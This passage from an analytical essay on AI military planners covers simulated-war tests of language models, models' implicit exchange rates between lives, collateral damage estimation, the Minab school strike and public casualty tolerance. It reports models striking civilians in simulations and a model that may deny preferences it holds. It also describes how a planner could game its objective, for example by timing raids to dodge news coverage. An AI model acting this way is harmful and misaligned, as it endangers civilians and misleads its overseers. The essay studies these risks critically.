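The theorem is therefore weak evidence about any particular planner. But it does give a reason to expect a planner that was safe when it compared ten plans may not be safe when it compares ten million, even if its objective stays the same.

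### Language models in a simulated war

Many planners in development rely on language models, which don't explicitly maximise a score when people use them. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such models are safe, but researchers can at least see how the models treat civilians without being given weights or rules.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each crisis began when one fictional country launched a surprise attack on its neighbour. The same model then played all six countries, including a distant power allied with the victim, for 14 turns. On every turn, each country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 30. Half were non-violent, such as peace talks or sanctions, and the rest were strikes: five on military targets, five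 on dual-use targets such as bridges and ports, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals. Drinkall told the models to treat their decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives, but gave them no rule about civilians.

Drinkall used four measures. Two count the strikes on civilian and on dual-use targets. The other two estimate how much harm a model tolerates, and are based on the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. For these, Drinkall assigned each type of civilian or dual-use strike a number of deaths, the average from the three deadliest matching events in a database of recent conflicts. A bridge counts as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. One measure averages these values over all such strikes, and the other takes the highest value in each run.

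| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Strikes on civilian targets per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models attacked civilian targets in some runs. Llama did so most often, and its worst strikes were deadlier than GPT-4o's. Only the gap between Llama and Gemini in the number of civilian strikes was statistically clear. That number differed little between crises set in the Middle East, Eastern Europe and the South China Sea.

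The models also chose deadlier targets as the crisis went on. Across all three, the average harm per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The chance that a run included a civilian strike on a given turn rose from 2.5% to 25.3%. Drinkall did not analyse the models' stated reasons. One possibility is that each attack in the record made the next seem more normal. Another is that retaliation mattered less to the models' choices as the crisis neared its known end on day 14.

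The percentages for whole runs make the models' usual conduct look worse than it was. Six countries with three actions on each of 14 turns can take 252 actions, so Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes were at most about 1.4% of the actions it could have taken. Even so, a military officer who proposed bombing a hospital once in every hundred decisions would soon be dismissed. Drinkall had no human players for comparison, and acknowledges that a list of actions with so many strikes on it may have encouraged aggression. Drinkall also based the death tolls on the worst events on record, so they can be used to compare models but not to predict casualties. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, and these results don't show whether the newer ones are less aggressive.

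A simpler test gives a model an unlawful order and checks whether it refuses. Drinkall cites one such test and argues that checking for refusals isn't enough. A model could refuse every order to bomb a hospital and still choose power stations and ports as targets 17 times in a crisis.

### Exchange rates between lives

A language model that has to choose between plans may also favour some victims over others. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences by giving 23 language models a long series of choices between two outcomes, drawn from a set of 500. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers also swapped the order of the options, and then looked for the set of values that best explained the answers:

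P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

μ is the average value a model places on an outcome, σ is how much the value varies from one answer to the next, and Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns the result into a probability. If two outcomes have the same μ, the model should choose each half the time. The larger models fitted this pattern better. The largest had circular preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, in fewer than 1% of the cases sampled.

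Once every outcome has a value, researchers can calculate how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to a life in another. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. They note that the model may deny this preference when asked directly. A commander who asked such a model for "the best plan" could therefore get one that put people of one nationality at greater risk to protect those of another, without the explanation revealing it.

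Later work suggests that these rates are much less stable than they look. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated a smaller version of the experiment with 50 outcomes and five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each question on its own and also as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The models' broad priorities hardly changed, but the exchange rates did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude it was 3.68 times. Rankings of human lives in different regions were among the least stable. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing one death below preventing an AI from modifying itself when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when it was writing a news article.

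A shift of that size could change which plan is chosen in the invented operation. Suppose a language model accepts up to 100 deaths per percentage point of success when it drafts a briefing, and 2.47 times as many, or 247, when it fills in a planning form. Plan A causes 240 more deaths than Plan B for each point of success it adds, so the model would choose Plan B in the briefing and, narrowly, Plan A in the form. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test military tasks or trade-offs between deaths and victory, so the real shift could be smaller or larger.

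It is also unclear whether these preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models produce better work for an outcome they value more. The main result, from 8,400 blind comparisons of quality, was that they did not, and this does not seem to be because the outcomes differed too little in value. The finding is more reassuring about effort than about planning, because a planner that ranks options is doing much the same thing as a model that answers "A" or "B".

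### From test models to fielded planners

Park and colleagues point out that most technical details and evaluations of complete planning systems are secret. They also cite reports that the US military has used Claude within the Maven Smart System to help prioritise potential targets. But a military model may have had extra training on doctrine, and it may work under strict rules about civilian sites, with lawyers and commanders checking its proposals. Those safeguards could make it far more careful than Drinkall's models, though training that rewards success in wargames could just as well make it less careful.

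A fielded planner may also use a language model to propose plans and a separate simulator to score them against an objective function. The model's preferences would then affect which plans are scored, and the objective function would determine which of those is chosen. Testers would need to examine both parts to find harms that the objective function omits and gentler plans that the model never proposes.

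The published experiments also do not test the wide search that worries the theorists. Drinkall's models chose from 30 ready-made actions and had no score to maximise. They could bomb a refugee camp but could not invent Plan A2. A planner could therefore do well on such a test and still, when searching millions of plans, push harm onto whatever its objective omits.

An armed force could test how its planner treats unlisted harms by removing the penalty for one harm from the planner's objective, running the planner again, and measuring how much of that harm the new plan causes. If removing the penalty for displacement raises the number of people the recommended plan displaces from 100,000 to 900,000, there may be a similar risk of large increases in harms that never had a penalty. The test relies on the planner's forecasts, so if its simulator can't predict who will flee or die, both plans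 may look equally harmless.

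## How well can civilian harm and the resentment it causes be predicted?

A penalty on civilian deaths multiplies a weight by a forecast of those deaths, so any error in the forecast carries over into the penalty. If a planner predicts that Plan A will kill 600 civilians when it would really kill 3,000, the planner will count only a fifth of the harm, however carefully the prime minister chose the weight.

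Armed forces already make such forecasts, one strike at a time, in a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the American version in a 2009 instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*. It has five steps:

1. Analysts confirm that the target is what they think it is and that the law allows an attack on it. They also check a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals.
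2. They draw a circle around the aim point, wide enough to cover the weapon's effects and its likely error, and look for civilian buildings inside it.
3. If they find any, they look for a smaller or more accurate weapon whose circle leaves those buildings out.
4. If that fails, they refine the attack, for instance with a fuse that makes the bomb burst underground.
5. If civilian buildings are still at risk, they estimate how many people the strike would kill or injure.

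Staff stop as soon as a step shows that no civilian building is in danger, so many strikes never get a casualty figure. Those that reach the fifth step get one from a simple product:

expected casualties = floor area affected × people per square metre × casualty factor

The casualty factor is the share of people inside the target that the strike would probably hurt. For example, a hypothetical block of workshops with 1,000 square metres of floor and two people per 100 square metres holds 20 people by day. With a casualty factor of one half, the estimate is 10 casualties. If only a quarter as many people are there at night, the estimate falls to 2.5, so a commander with a low non-combatant casualty cut-off value might wait until dark.

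### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes that the weapon works and lands where it should. It leaves out passers-by who could not have been predicted from intelligence, and secondary explosions like the one in Mosul. The density tables describe a typical building of each kind, so a cellar where forty neighbours are sheltering gets the same estimate as an ordinary cellar.

There is a larger gap at the first step, when analysts decide whether a building is a military target. Once they accept it as one, the remaining steps deal mainly with what stands around it. If the building is actually a school, choosing the fuse carefully only makes it more certain that the children inside will die.

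In *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* (2011), the law professor Gregory McNeal reported military figures on the US procedure for estimating and limiting collateral damage. According to these figures, fewer than 1% of pre-planned operations that followed the procedure harmed civilians. Mistaken identity explained 70% of those cases and faulty weapons 22%. Commanders had knowingly accepted the harm in the remaining 8%.

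Those figures depend on the military knowing whom it has killed. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated 103 air strikes in northern Iraq on the ground. They found that one in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the US-led coalition acknowledged. In a later investigation for the New York Times, Khan compared the Pentagon's casualty files with what she found at the sites. The Pentagon had attributed 4% of cases to mistaken identity, but Khan found it in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. In one of them, a 2016 strike on the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, US forces reported killing 85 fighters but had killed more than 120 villagers.

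Most of this evidence compares deaths with official counts made afterwards. Less of it compares deaths with estimates made beforehand, because armed forces rarely publish them. The share of failures due to mistaken identity ranges from 4% to 70%, depending on the war and who did the counting, so no single correction factor would be safe to build into a planner.

Rare mistakes can still dominate the total. For each strike, a fuller forecast would be:

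expected deaths = (1 − m) × d + m × w

Here m is the chance that the target is wrong, d is the ordinary estimate of deaths, and w is the number of people who would die if the target is wrong. If the ordinary estimate is 0.3 deaths for each of 1,000 strikes, the forecast total is 300. If 1% of those strikes hit the wrong building and kill 30 people each, the true total is about 600, twice the forecast.

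### Deaths that come later

People also die because a bombed power station no longer runs the water pumps, or because a diabetic can't get insulin. Collateral damage estimates cover the effects of the blast, so they miss nearly all of these deaths. The demographer Beth Daponte estimated that the 1991 Gulf War killed about 3,500 Iraqi civilians directly, and that about 111,000 people died from its later effects on health. The second figure is much less certain because it depends on surveys of child mortality in a country that was under sanctions and whose government had just put down an uprising.

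The Geneva Declaration Secretariat, which tracked armed violence for a group of governments, compared many conflicts in *Global Burden of Armed Violence* (2008). In most of them, between three and fifteen people died indirectly for each person who died by violence, and the Secretariat suggested four to one as a cautious average. The ratio, which was close to zero in Kosovo, depends on people's health and wealth before the war and on how soon aid arrived.

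If Plan A's bombs killed 600 people directly, a ratio of four indirect deaths to each direct death would bring the total to the 3,000 in the table. A ratio of three would give 2,400, and a ratio of fifteen would give 9,600. So even a perfect forecast of the bombs' direct effects would leave the total uncertain by a factor of four.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the opening hour of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the southern city of Minab while children were in class. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound.

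One strike in Iran still has no final death toll, though investigators and reporters have studied it for months. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives the city prosecutor's figure of 156 and an independent count of 157, of whom 123 were children. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the toll at 175 or more in the second week of the war. Iranian state media reported 168 dead according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, but 168 children and 14 adults according to Egypt Independent. The highest of these totals, 182, is about a sixth more than the lowest. Counts are presumably less reliable for an ordinary strike in a closed war zone, and a planner's forecasts can't be checked more precisely than the deaths are counted.

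The evidence that the United States fired the missile is strong. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry indicated US responsibility within two weeks, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. His command received the inquiry's findings in April, but the Pentagon has not released them. An official told Egypt Independent that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

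In September a fact-finding mission of independent experts, set up by the UN Human Rights Council, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission found that US forces did not adequately verify intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. It also found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and showed no sign of military use. The experts concluded that the US had known of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. They also concluded that the strike was aimed at the school building, which rules out a stray missile meant for the compound next door.

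The White House and the State Department rejected the UN fact-finding mission's report on U.S. strikes in Iran, and the report is not legally binding. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose, but the mission's finding of recklessness doesn't require the attack to have been intentional. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the lawyer Gabor Rona writes that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

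The mission also examined a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd on the same day. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) describes missiles that released clouds of tungsten pellets over the complex and nearby homes, killing 22 civilians. Central Command denies striking the city. If the mission is right, the Lamerd strike failed at the third step, the choice of weapon, whereas the Minab strike failed at the first. Washington has not published a collateral damage estimate for either strike. An estimate for Minab could have been very low, even with correct arithmetic, if it treated the school as a military building.

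### What part did AI play?

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to US officials, the Maven Smart System helped identify top-priority targets in Iran and choose weapons for them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes there. AI was therefore part of the process that led to the strike in a general sense, but what it contributed to this particular target is disputed.

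Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, believes a person made the final decision, but he was not part of the inquiry. Semafor's sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed staff working from outdated information. These accounts can all be true. An officer might approve a site because a system recommended it, based on an old database entry that listed it as military.

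The old entry in the target database seems to matter more than the software that passed it on. ProPublica cites a Washington Post report that the school was on a US target list. The Decoder describes flaws in the target databases overseen by the Defense Intelligence Agency and a delayed move to a newer database. It also says the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, Semafor reports, but someone had to compare new pictures with old ones to notice these changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

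Older figures on Maven's accuracy are a poor guide here because they measure how often it identifies objects correctly, whereas whoever looked at the Minab site was wrong about what the building was for. A sharper camera would not have corrected that error. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad weather, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time.

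More AI could well have prevented this mistake. A program can compare every target with public maps each morning, which no staff has time to do by hand, and flag anything odd for a person to check. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. But such checks help only if someone has time to act on the warnings. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted that human approval is enough to keep people in control (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

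### Early AI targeting in Somalia

*Maven's dawn*, an Airwars study (Shabibi, 2026), examines how AI affected civilian harm in an earlier war. Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived at a US special forces base in Somalia in December 2017, after being trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after the software was introduced, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

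This is a before-and-after comparison, which can't separate the software's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes was rising. More strikes under looser rules would probably have killed more civilians with or without AI. The number of strikes that Maven aided is also secret, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. A convincing test would need a list of the strikes Maven aided, or a rollout in which some units got the software months before similar ones.

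The study weakens the claim that AI had already made targeting safer. If the software had greatly reduced harm, one might expect some sign of it, though the looser rules could have hidden a modest benefit.

Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria that shows one way better detection can hurt people. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. It did not identify the people inside, and the ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle. The survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

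### The loss of the people who counted

The US programme to reduce civilian harm, which the Trump administration ended in 2025, had addressed several of the gaps that Minab exposed. According to Allam, it called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack. Current and former officials told her that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year, which is plausible but impossible to check.

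The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian harm and is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. At Central Command, which runs the war in Iran, the team for reducing civilian harm went from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

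For an AI planner, the database may be the most serious loss. Weather forecasters improve because they learn every day whether it rained. A planner that forecasts civilian deaths needs the same feedback, and an assistant that assesses cases faster can't supply it if nobody investigates what happened on the ground. The Pentagon still publishes a total. It acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, but that count left out deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

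### Does harm breed resistance?

Forecasting resentment is harder still, because it requires a forecast of deaths and then a forecast of how people will respond to them.

Asking a villager in a war zone whether he supports the insurgents could get him killed, so the political scientists Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai measured support indirectly. In early 2011 they surveyed 2,754 men in 204 Afghan villages, all in mainly Pashtun provinces. They asked the men about policies such as prison reform, and told some of them, chosen at random, that the Taliban or the NATO-led force backed the policy. If men who were told that the Taliban backed prison reform liked it more than men who were told of no backer, the difference measured sympathy for the Taliban.

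In *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013), Lyall, Blair and Imai report that men in Afghan villages who had suffered harm from the NATO-led force supported it less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban did not raise support for the NATO-led force. A planner that expected harm by the enemy to offset harm by its own side would have been wrong in these villages. The researchers randomly assigned the wording of the survey questions but could not randomly assign harm, so some of the difference in support may have existed before anyone was hurt.

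Generals care more about attacks than about hostile opinions. Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), tracked weekly violence in Iraq's districts from 2004 to 2009. Insurgent attacks in a district tended to rise after coalition forces killed civilians there, and to fall after insurgents did. Condra and Shapiro think this is mainly because people who are angry with one side stop telling it where the other side hides its bombs. But attacks did not rise after coalition killings in mixed districts, or fall after insurgent killings in Sunni districts, where the insurgency was most popular.

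In an earlier working paper, Condra, Shapiro and two colleagues estimated the size of the effect in Afghanistan. A typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians caused about two casualties, and about six additional violent incidents followed in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. Using the same methods, they found no comparable cycle of revenge in Iraq.

In all of these studies, civilians may have died where fighting was already getting worse, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin avoided this problem by using American records from Vietnam. The US military collected answers to 169 questions about each South Vietnamese hamlet, and a computer combined them into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded it to a whole number. Planners who allocated air strikes saw only the rounded score. A hamlet with 2.49 therefore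 looked a full grade less secure than one with 2.51 and was more likely to be bombed, though the two were practically identical. Comparing hamlets on either side of such thresholds comes close to an experiment.

In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), Dell and Querubin report that going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a Viet Cong guerrilla squad was active locally by 27 percentage points (the average chance was 38%). Bombing also weakened local government and reduced participation in non-communist civic groups. This is the best causal evidence of the four, but it applies to hamlets near a threshold. It also measures the effect of bombing as a whole, including ruined homes and fields, so it can't be converted into a number of guerrillas per civilian death.

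### Chechnya

Lyall found the opposite in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009). Russian artillery shelled Chechen villages between 2000 and 2005, often under a doctrine of firing at random intervals to harass the population, and sometimes because the gunners were drunk. Lyall paired shelled villages with similar villages that were not shelled, and compared how insurgent attacks changed from the 90 days before the shelling to the 90 days after. Attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. Deadlier shelling did not provoke more attacks.

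The randomness makes this study hard to dismiss. The shelling may have killed or scattered the fighters, or villagers may have begged them to stay away. The ninety-day window would also miss a bereaved boy who joins an armed group years later. Still, the study is evidence against the claim that brutality always defeats itself.

In *Bombing to Lose?*, Lyall later studied nearly 23,000 air strikes and low warning flights in Afghanistan and found that insurgent attacks rose after air strikes. Civilian deaths explained little of the rise. He suggests that insurgents fought back to protect their reputation for toughness. If so, a strike that kills no civilians can also provoke more attacks, and a planner that predicts resentment only from civilian deaths will fail to predict those attacks.

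### Attitudes decades later

Anger can pass from people who were harmed to their descendants. In 2014, seventy years after Stalin deported the Crimean Tatars to Central Asia, Noam Lupu and Leonid Peisakhin interviewed three generations of Crimean Tatar families. They report in *The Legacy of Political Violence across Generations* (2017) that descendants of those who suffered most identified more strongly as victims, were more hostile to Russia and took more part in politics, though most of them had never seen the deportation.

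National resentment can fade after a war, as it did in Vietnam. The Pew Research Center found in 2017 that 84% of Vietnamese had a favourable view of the United States, one of the highest figures anywhere, although American bombs had killed many of their parents and grandparents. Most Vietnamese were born after the war, and fear of China gives them a reason to like Americans. A national average can also hide bitterness in the places that suffered most. Still, a planner that forecast lasting national hatred in 1968 would have been badly wrong, and to do better it would have had to foresee half a century of trade and diplomacy.

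### What a planner could use

Applying the Afghan estimate of three additional violent incidents per casualty to the 2,400 deaths that separate Plan A from Plan B would give a forecast of 7,200 more attacks. Using the Chechen estimate would give a forecast of about a quarter fewer attacks. Neither number belongs in an objective function, because the first extrapolates from small incidents to a massacre and the second comes from one war over 90 days.

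A wide range that varies by place would better reflect the uncertainty about how civilian harm affects later attacks. The estimate should include the possibility of no effect and have a separate part for long-term hostility, which no study of weekly attacks can measure.

An AI planner needs a penalty for civilian deaths that is separate from any effect they have on resistance. Otherwise, a planner that learned from Chechnya could favor shelling villages if it predicts fewer attacks as a result. Giving it no credit for lower resentment would not fully prevent this, because fewer attacks would still raise its predicted chance of achieving the stated aim.

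The penalty can work with rough forecasts when the plans' forecast death tolls are far apart. Under the earlier penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 deaths, Plan B scored highest of the three original plans. If the forecasts for all three are wrong by the same factor, Plan B still beats Plan A unless the true tolls are less than about 0.42 times the forecasts, and it still beats Plan C unless they are more than 6.25 times the forecasts. Plan A scores even lower if heavy bombing causes more indirect deaths than the planner expects. But if two plans have forecasts of 600 and 700 deaths, and the errors are as large as those in Iraq and Syria, a planner has no good grounds for saying which plan would kill fewer people.

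## When do a country's own casualties become a political cost?

Armed forces know the names of their own dead, so they can usually check a forecast of soldiers' deaths far more easily than a forecast of civilian deaths. The political damage that soldiers' deaths will do to a government is harder to forecast. It depends on casualty tolerance, which is how far public support for a war survives deaths among the country's own forces. Political scientists, mostly American, have studied casualty tolerance since the Vietnam War and still disagree about what determines it.

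### Mueller's logarithmic rule

John Mueller compared opinion polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973). Support was high at first in both wars, then fell with the logarithm of American casualties:

support = a − b × log₁₀(casualties)

Here a sets the starting level, and b is the number of percentage points lost each time casualties grow tenfold. Mueller put b at about 15. If deaths are a constant share of casualties, about 15 points are lost as deaths rise from 100 to 1,000, and another 15 as they rise from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second increase involves ten times as many deaths.

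Mueller's explanation, quoted in *Mueller on Iraq*, is that reluctant supporters turn against a war early, leaving the more committed ones. He saw the same pattern in the Iraq War.

The fit between the death toll and falling support is less impressive than it looks, because a war's running death toll, length and expense can all only rise. If support fell because of the war's length or expense, it would track the death toll too.

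### Recent and local deaths

Under Mueller's rule, 1,000 deaths over five years lower support as much as 1,000 deaths last month. Gartner and Segura went back to his data in *War, casualties, and public opinion* and argued that recent deaths matter as well as the total. *The Multiple Effects of Casualties on Public Support for War* (Gartner, 2008) then reported six experiments, three of them about Iraq, in which both higher recent losses and a rising trend lowered support. Gartner argues that people use deaths to judge where a war is heading, so a month of heavy losses lowers support more if the month before was better.

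Who dies also matters. In an earlier study of California during the Vietnam War, Gartner and two colleagues found that recent deaths from people's own county helped explain their views of the war. *Reassessing American Casualty Sensitivity* describes two survey experiments in which Americans became less willing to accept casualties after learning that poorer communities had suffered more of the deaths in past wars.

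The evidence from Iraq is mixed. *Did the Iraq War Have a Body Bag Effect?* (2012) analysed more than 400 polls from the first six years of the war and found that total deaths explained the fall in support better than recent deaths.

### Expected success

Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver (2006) argue in *Success Matters* that Americans will accept deaths in a war they think is right and expect to win. Each belief strengthens the effect of the other, but the expectation of success matters more. On this account, 500 deaths in a war that seems to be going well could do a president less political damage than 50 in one that seems hopeless.

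This would explain why voters put up with enormous losses in the Second World War. But people who already support a war have a motive to tell a pollster that it is going well, so a strong link between support and optimism doesn't show which came first.

### Party leaders

Adam Berinsky doubts that most people weigh deaths against success. In *Assuming the Costs of War* (2007), he describes a survey experiment from the summer of 2004, when about 900 Americans had died in Iraq. Some participants estimated the death toll, and a randomly chosen part of that group was then told the true figure. Others received the figure without guessing, and a final group neither guessed nor received it. About half of the guesses were roughly right, and most of the rest were too low. Learning the true toll did not significantly change support for the war, even among people who had guessed too low.

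Berinsky argues instead that people take cues from political leaders. When the leaders of both parties back a war, most voters do too, and when the leaders split, voters split along party lines. Voters can also take cues from leaders they dislike, by opposing whatever those leaders support.

Another survey experiment gave people competing messages from party leaders along with news of casualties. Partisans generally ignored the casualties, but became more sensitive to them when they saw a dispute within their own party. Independents responded to the casualties whatever the leaders said.

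Berinsky found that correcting people's beliefs about the number of deaths did little to change their support for the war, but the deaths themselves may still reduce it. For example, a congressman who has attended six funerals in his district may turn against the war, and voters who never learn the national toll may follow him.

### The 2026 war with Iran

American losses in Iran have been small by historical standards. Frank (2026), in *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23*, reports 23 deaths by the end of October, 11 of them from enemy fire, and 865 wounded. The war was unpopular long before that. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) compared it with two earlier wars, at the point when about six in ten Americans thought each was a mistake:

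| War | Date | American deaths by then |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 1971 | More than 50,000 |
| Iraq | Spring 2006 | 2,402 |
| Iran | Late April 2026 | 13 |

If all wars started from the same level of support, Mueller's rule would predict about 34 points more support after 13 deaths than after 2,402. The rule can fit both wars if each has its own starting level, but it doesn't explain what sets that level. In the Iran war, the low starting level accounts for most of the opposition. KSL's *Just 1 in 4 Americans say they back US strikes on Iran* reports that only about one in four Americans approved of the strikes in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed before the military announced any American deaths. About 70% had backed the Iraq War in its early months, according to Defense News' *Just one in three Americans backs Iran war*.

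The rule fits later polls better. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviews polls in which support fell from 40% in early March to 30% in late July. The death toll rose from roughly seven to 18 in that time, which by Mueller's rule should have lowered support by about six points. With so few deaths and a margin of error of several points, this is only weak evidence for the rule.

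Berinsky's account fits the polls best. *Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran* (Shepard and Daniller, 2026) reports that in March, 71% of Republicans and people who lean Republican thought the decision to use force was right, while 88% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic thought it was wrong. Ramsay and Gallagher point out that leading Democrats took few positions on the war beyond demanding a vote in Congress. But Democratic voters could take their cue from President Trump and oppose the war because he had started it.

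Republicans later divided according to their loyalty to Trump. YouGov (2026) measured net support for the war as the share who thought it was the right decision minus the share who thought it was wrong. Between April and July, net support fell from +75 to +72 among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement and from +18 to −20 among other Republicans, although the death toll was the same for both groups.

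The success account is harder to judge. Only 15% of Americans thought the United States had won or was winning, according to a University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll, and Reifler and colleagues would expect low support as a result. But 33% of Republicans thought so, compared with 4% of Democrats, which suggests that people judged the war's progress partly by who was running it. Military successes did little to improve voters' views, according to the Daily Herald. Pitas (2026) reported that two-thirds of Americans in March favoured a quick end to the war even if the country missed some of its goals, so many people may not have wanted victory enough to wait for it.

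Events in July offer some support for Gartner. Four Americans died in renewed fighting, and Republican approval of Trump's handling of Iran fell from 71% to 61% in a month, according to AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026). But gas prices may also have contributed to the fall. In the same poll, 40% of Americans called the cost of gas a major source of stress, up from 27% just before the war.

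Deaths still mattered, perhaps because so many people saw no good reason for them. After seven Americans had died, 63% of respondents in a Washington Post poll cited by the Daily Herald called the number of casualties unacceptable. For the first three months of the invasion of Iraq, majorities called the casualties acceptable, though far more Americans were dying. In November 2026, just after Trump's party had lost the midterm elections badly, 71% of Americans, including 51% of Republicans, wanted Congress to end the war with Iran (Lange, 2026, *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*).

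### Why no fixed number works

A prime minister might set an AI planner's limit on soldiers' deaths by asking voters how many they would accept. Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi asked Americans this in the late 1990s. The average answer was about 6,900 deaths to stabilise a democracy in Congo, 20,000 to defend Taiwan and 30,000 to stop Iraq from getting weapons of mass destruction. A few very large answers raised these averages.

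Even so, the figure for Iraq was a poor forecast. Most Americans thought the war was a mistake by the time 2,402 had died, less than a tenth of the number they had supposedly been willing to accept. By then the occupation was going badly, and it was clear that Iraq had no such weapons, so the purpose for which voters had accepted deaths no longer existed.

A planner could instead forecast support for each plan and lose points when support falls. What it would then do depends on which account of public opinion is right:

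| Account | What turns voters against a war | An easy way to keep their support |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller | The total number of casualties | Avoid early deaths and worry less about later ones |
| Gartner | Recent, rising or local deaths | Spread deaths out over time and across regions |
| Reifler and colleagues | Doubts that the war is right or winnable | Win, or appear to be winning |
| Berinsky | Opposition from leaders they trust | Keep party leaders united |

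Several of these tactics would not save any lives. For example, losing 100 soldiers over a year might do a government less political damage than losing 100 in a week.

### Managing the news

An even simpler way to limit the political cost of deaths would be to keep the public from noticing them. One study of 26,776 people in nine countries with troops in Afghanistan compared interviews that happened to take place at different times relative to those countries' losses. Deaths increased demand for withdrawal, but much less when a major sports match pushed them out of the news. A planner that learned this pattern and lost points for lost support would have a reason to schedule its riskiest raids during major sports events, such as the week of a World Cup final.

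A government can also lower its reported death toll by changing how it counts. In July 2026 the Pentagon moved four dead Americans from its Iran war list to a new category, "Overseas Operations", cutting the listed toll from 18 to 14 (CBS News, *Pentagon lists 4 killed in Iran war under "Overseas Operations Casualties"*, 2026). A US official told The Intercept (2026) that the new method was "designed to obscure the count". Senators demanded a full accounting in a letter released by Senator Kelly's office (2026).

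By the end of October, the original category listed 15 deaths and 417 wounded, and the new one listed eight deaths and 448 wounded, according to Frank. The original category alone therefore left out a third of the dead and more than half of the wounded. The Pentagon also raised the total after the Washington Post reported that the count might have left out at least four deaths, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US updates count of service members killed in Operation Epic Fury*.

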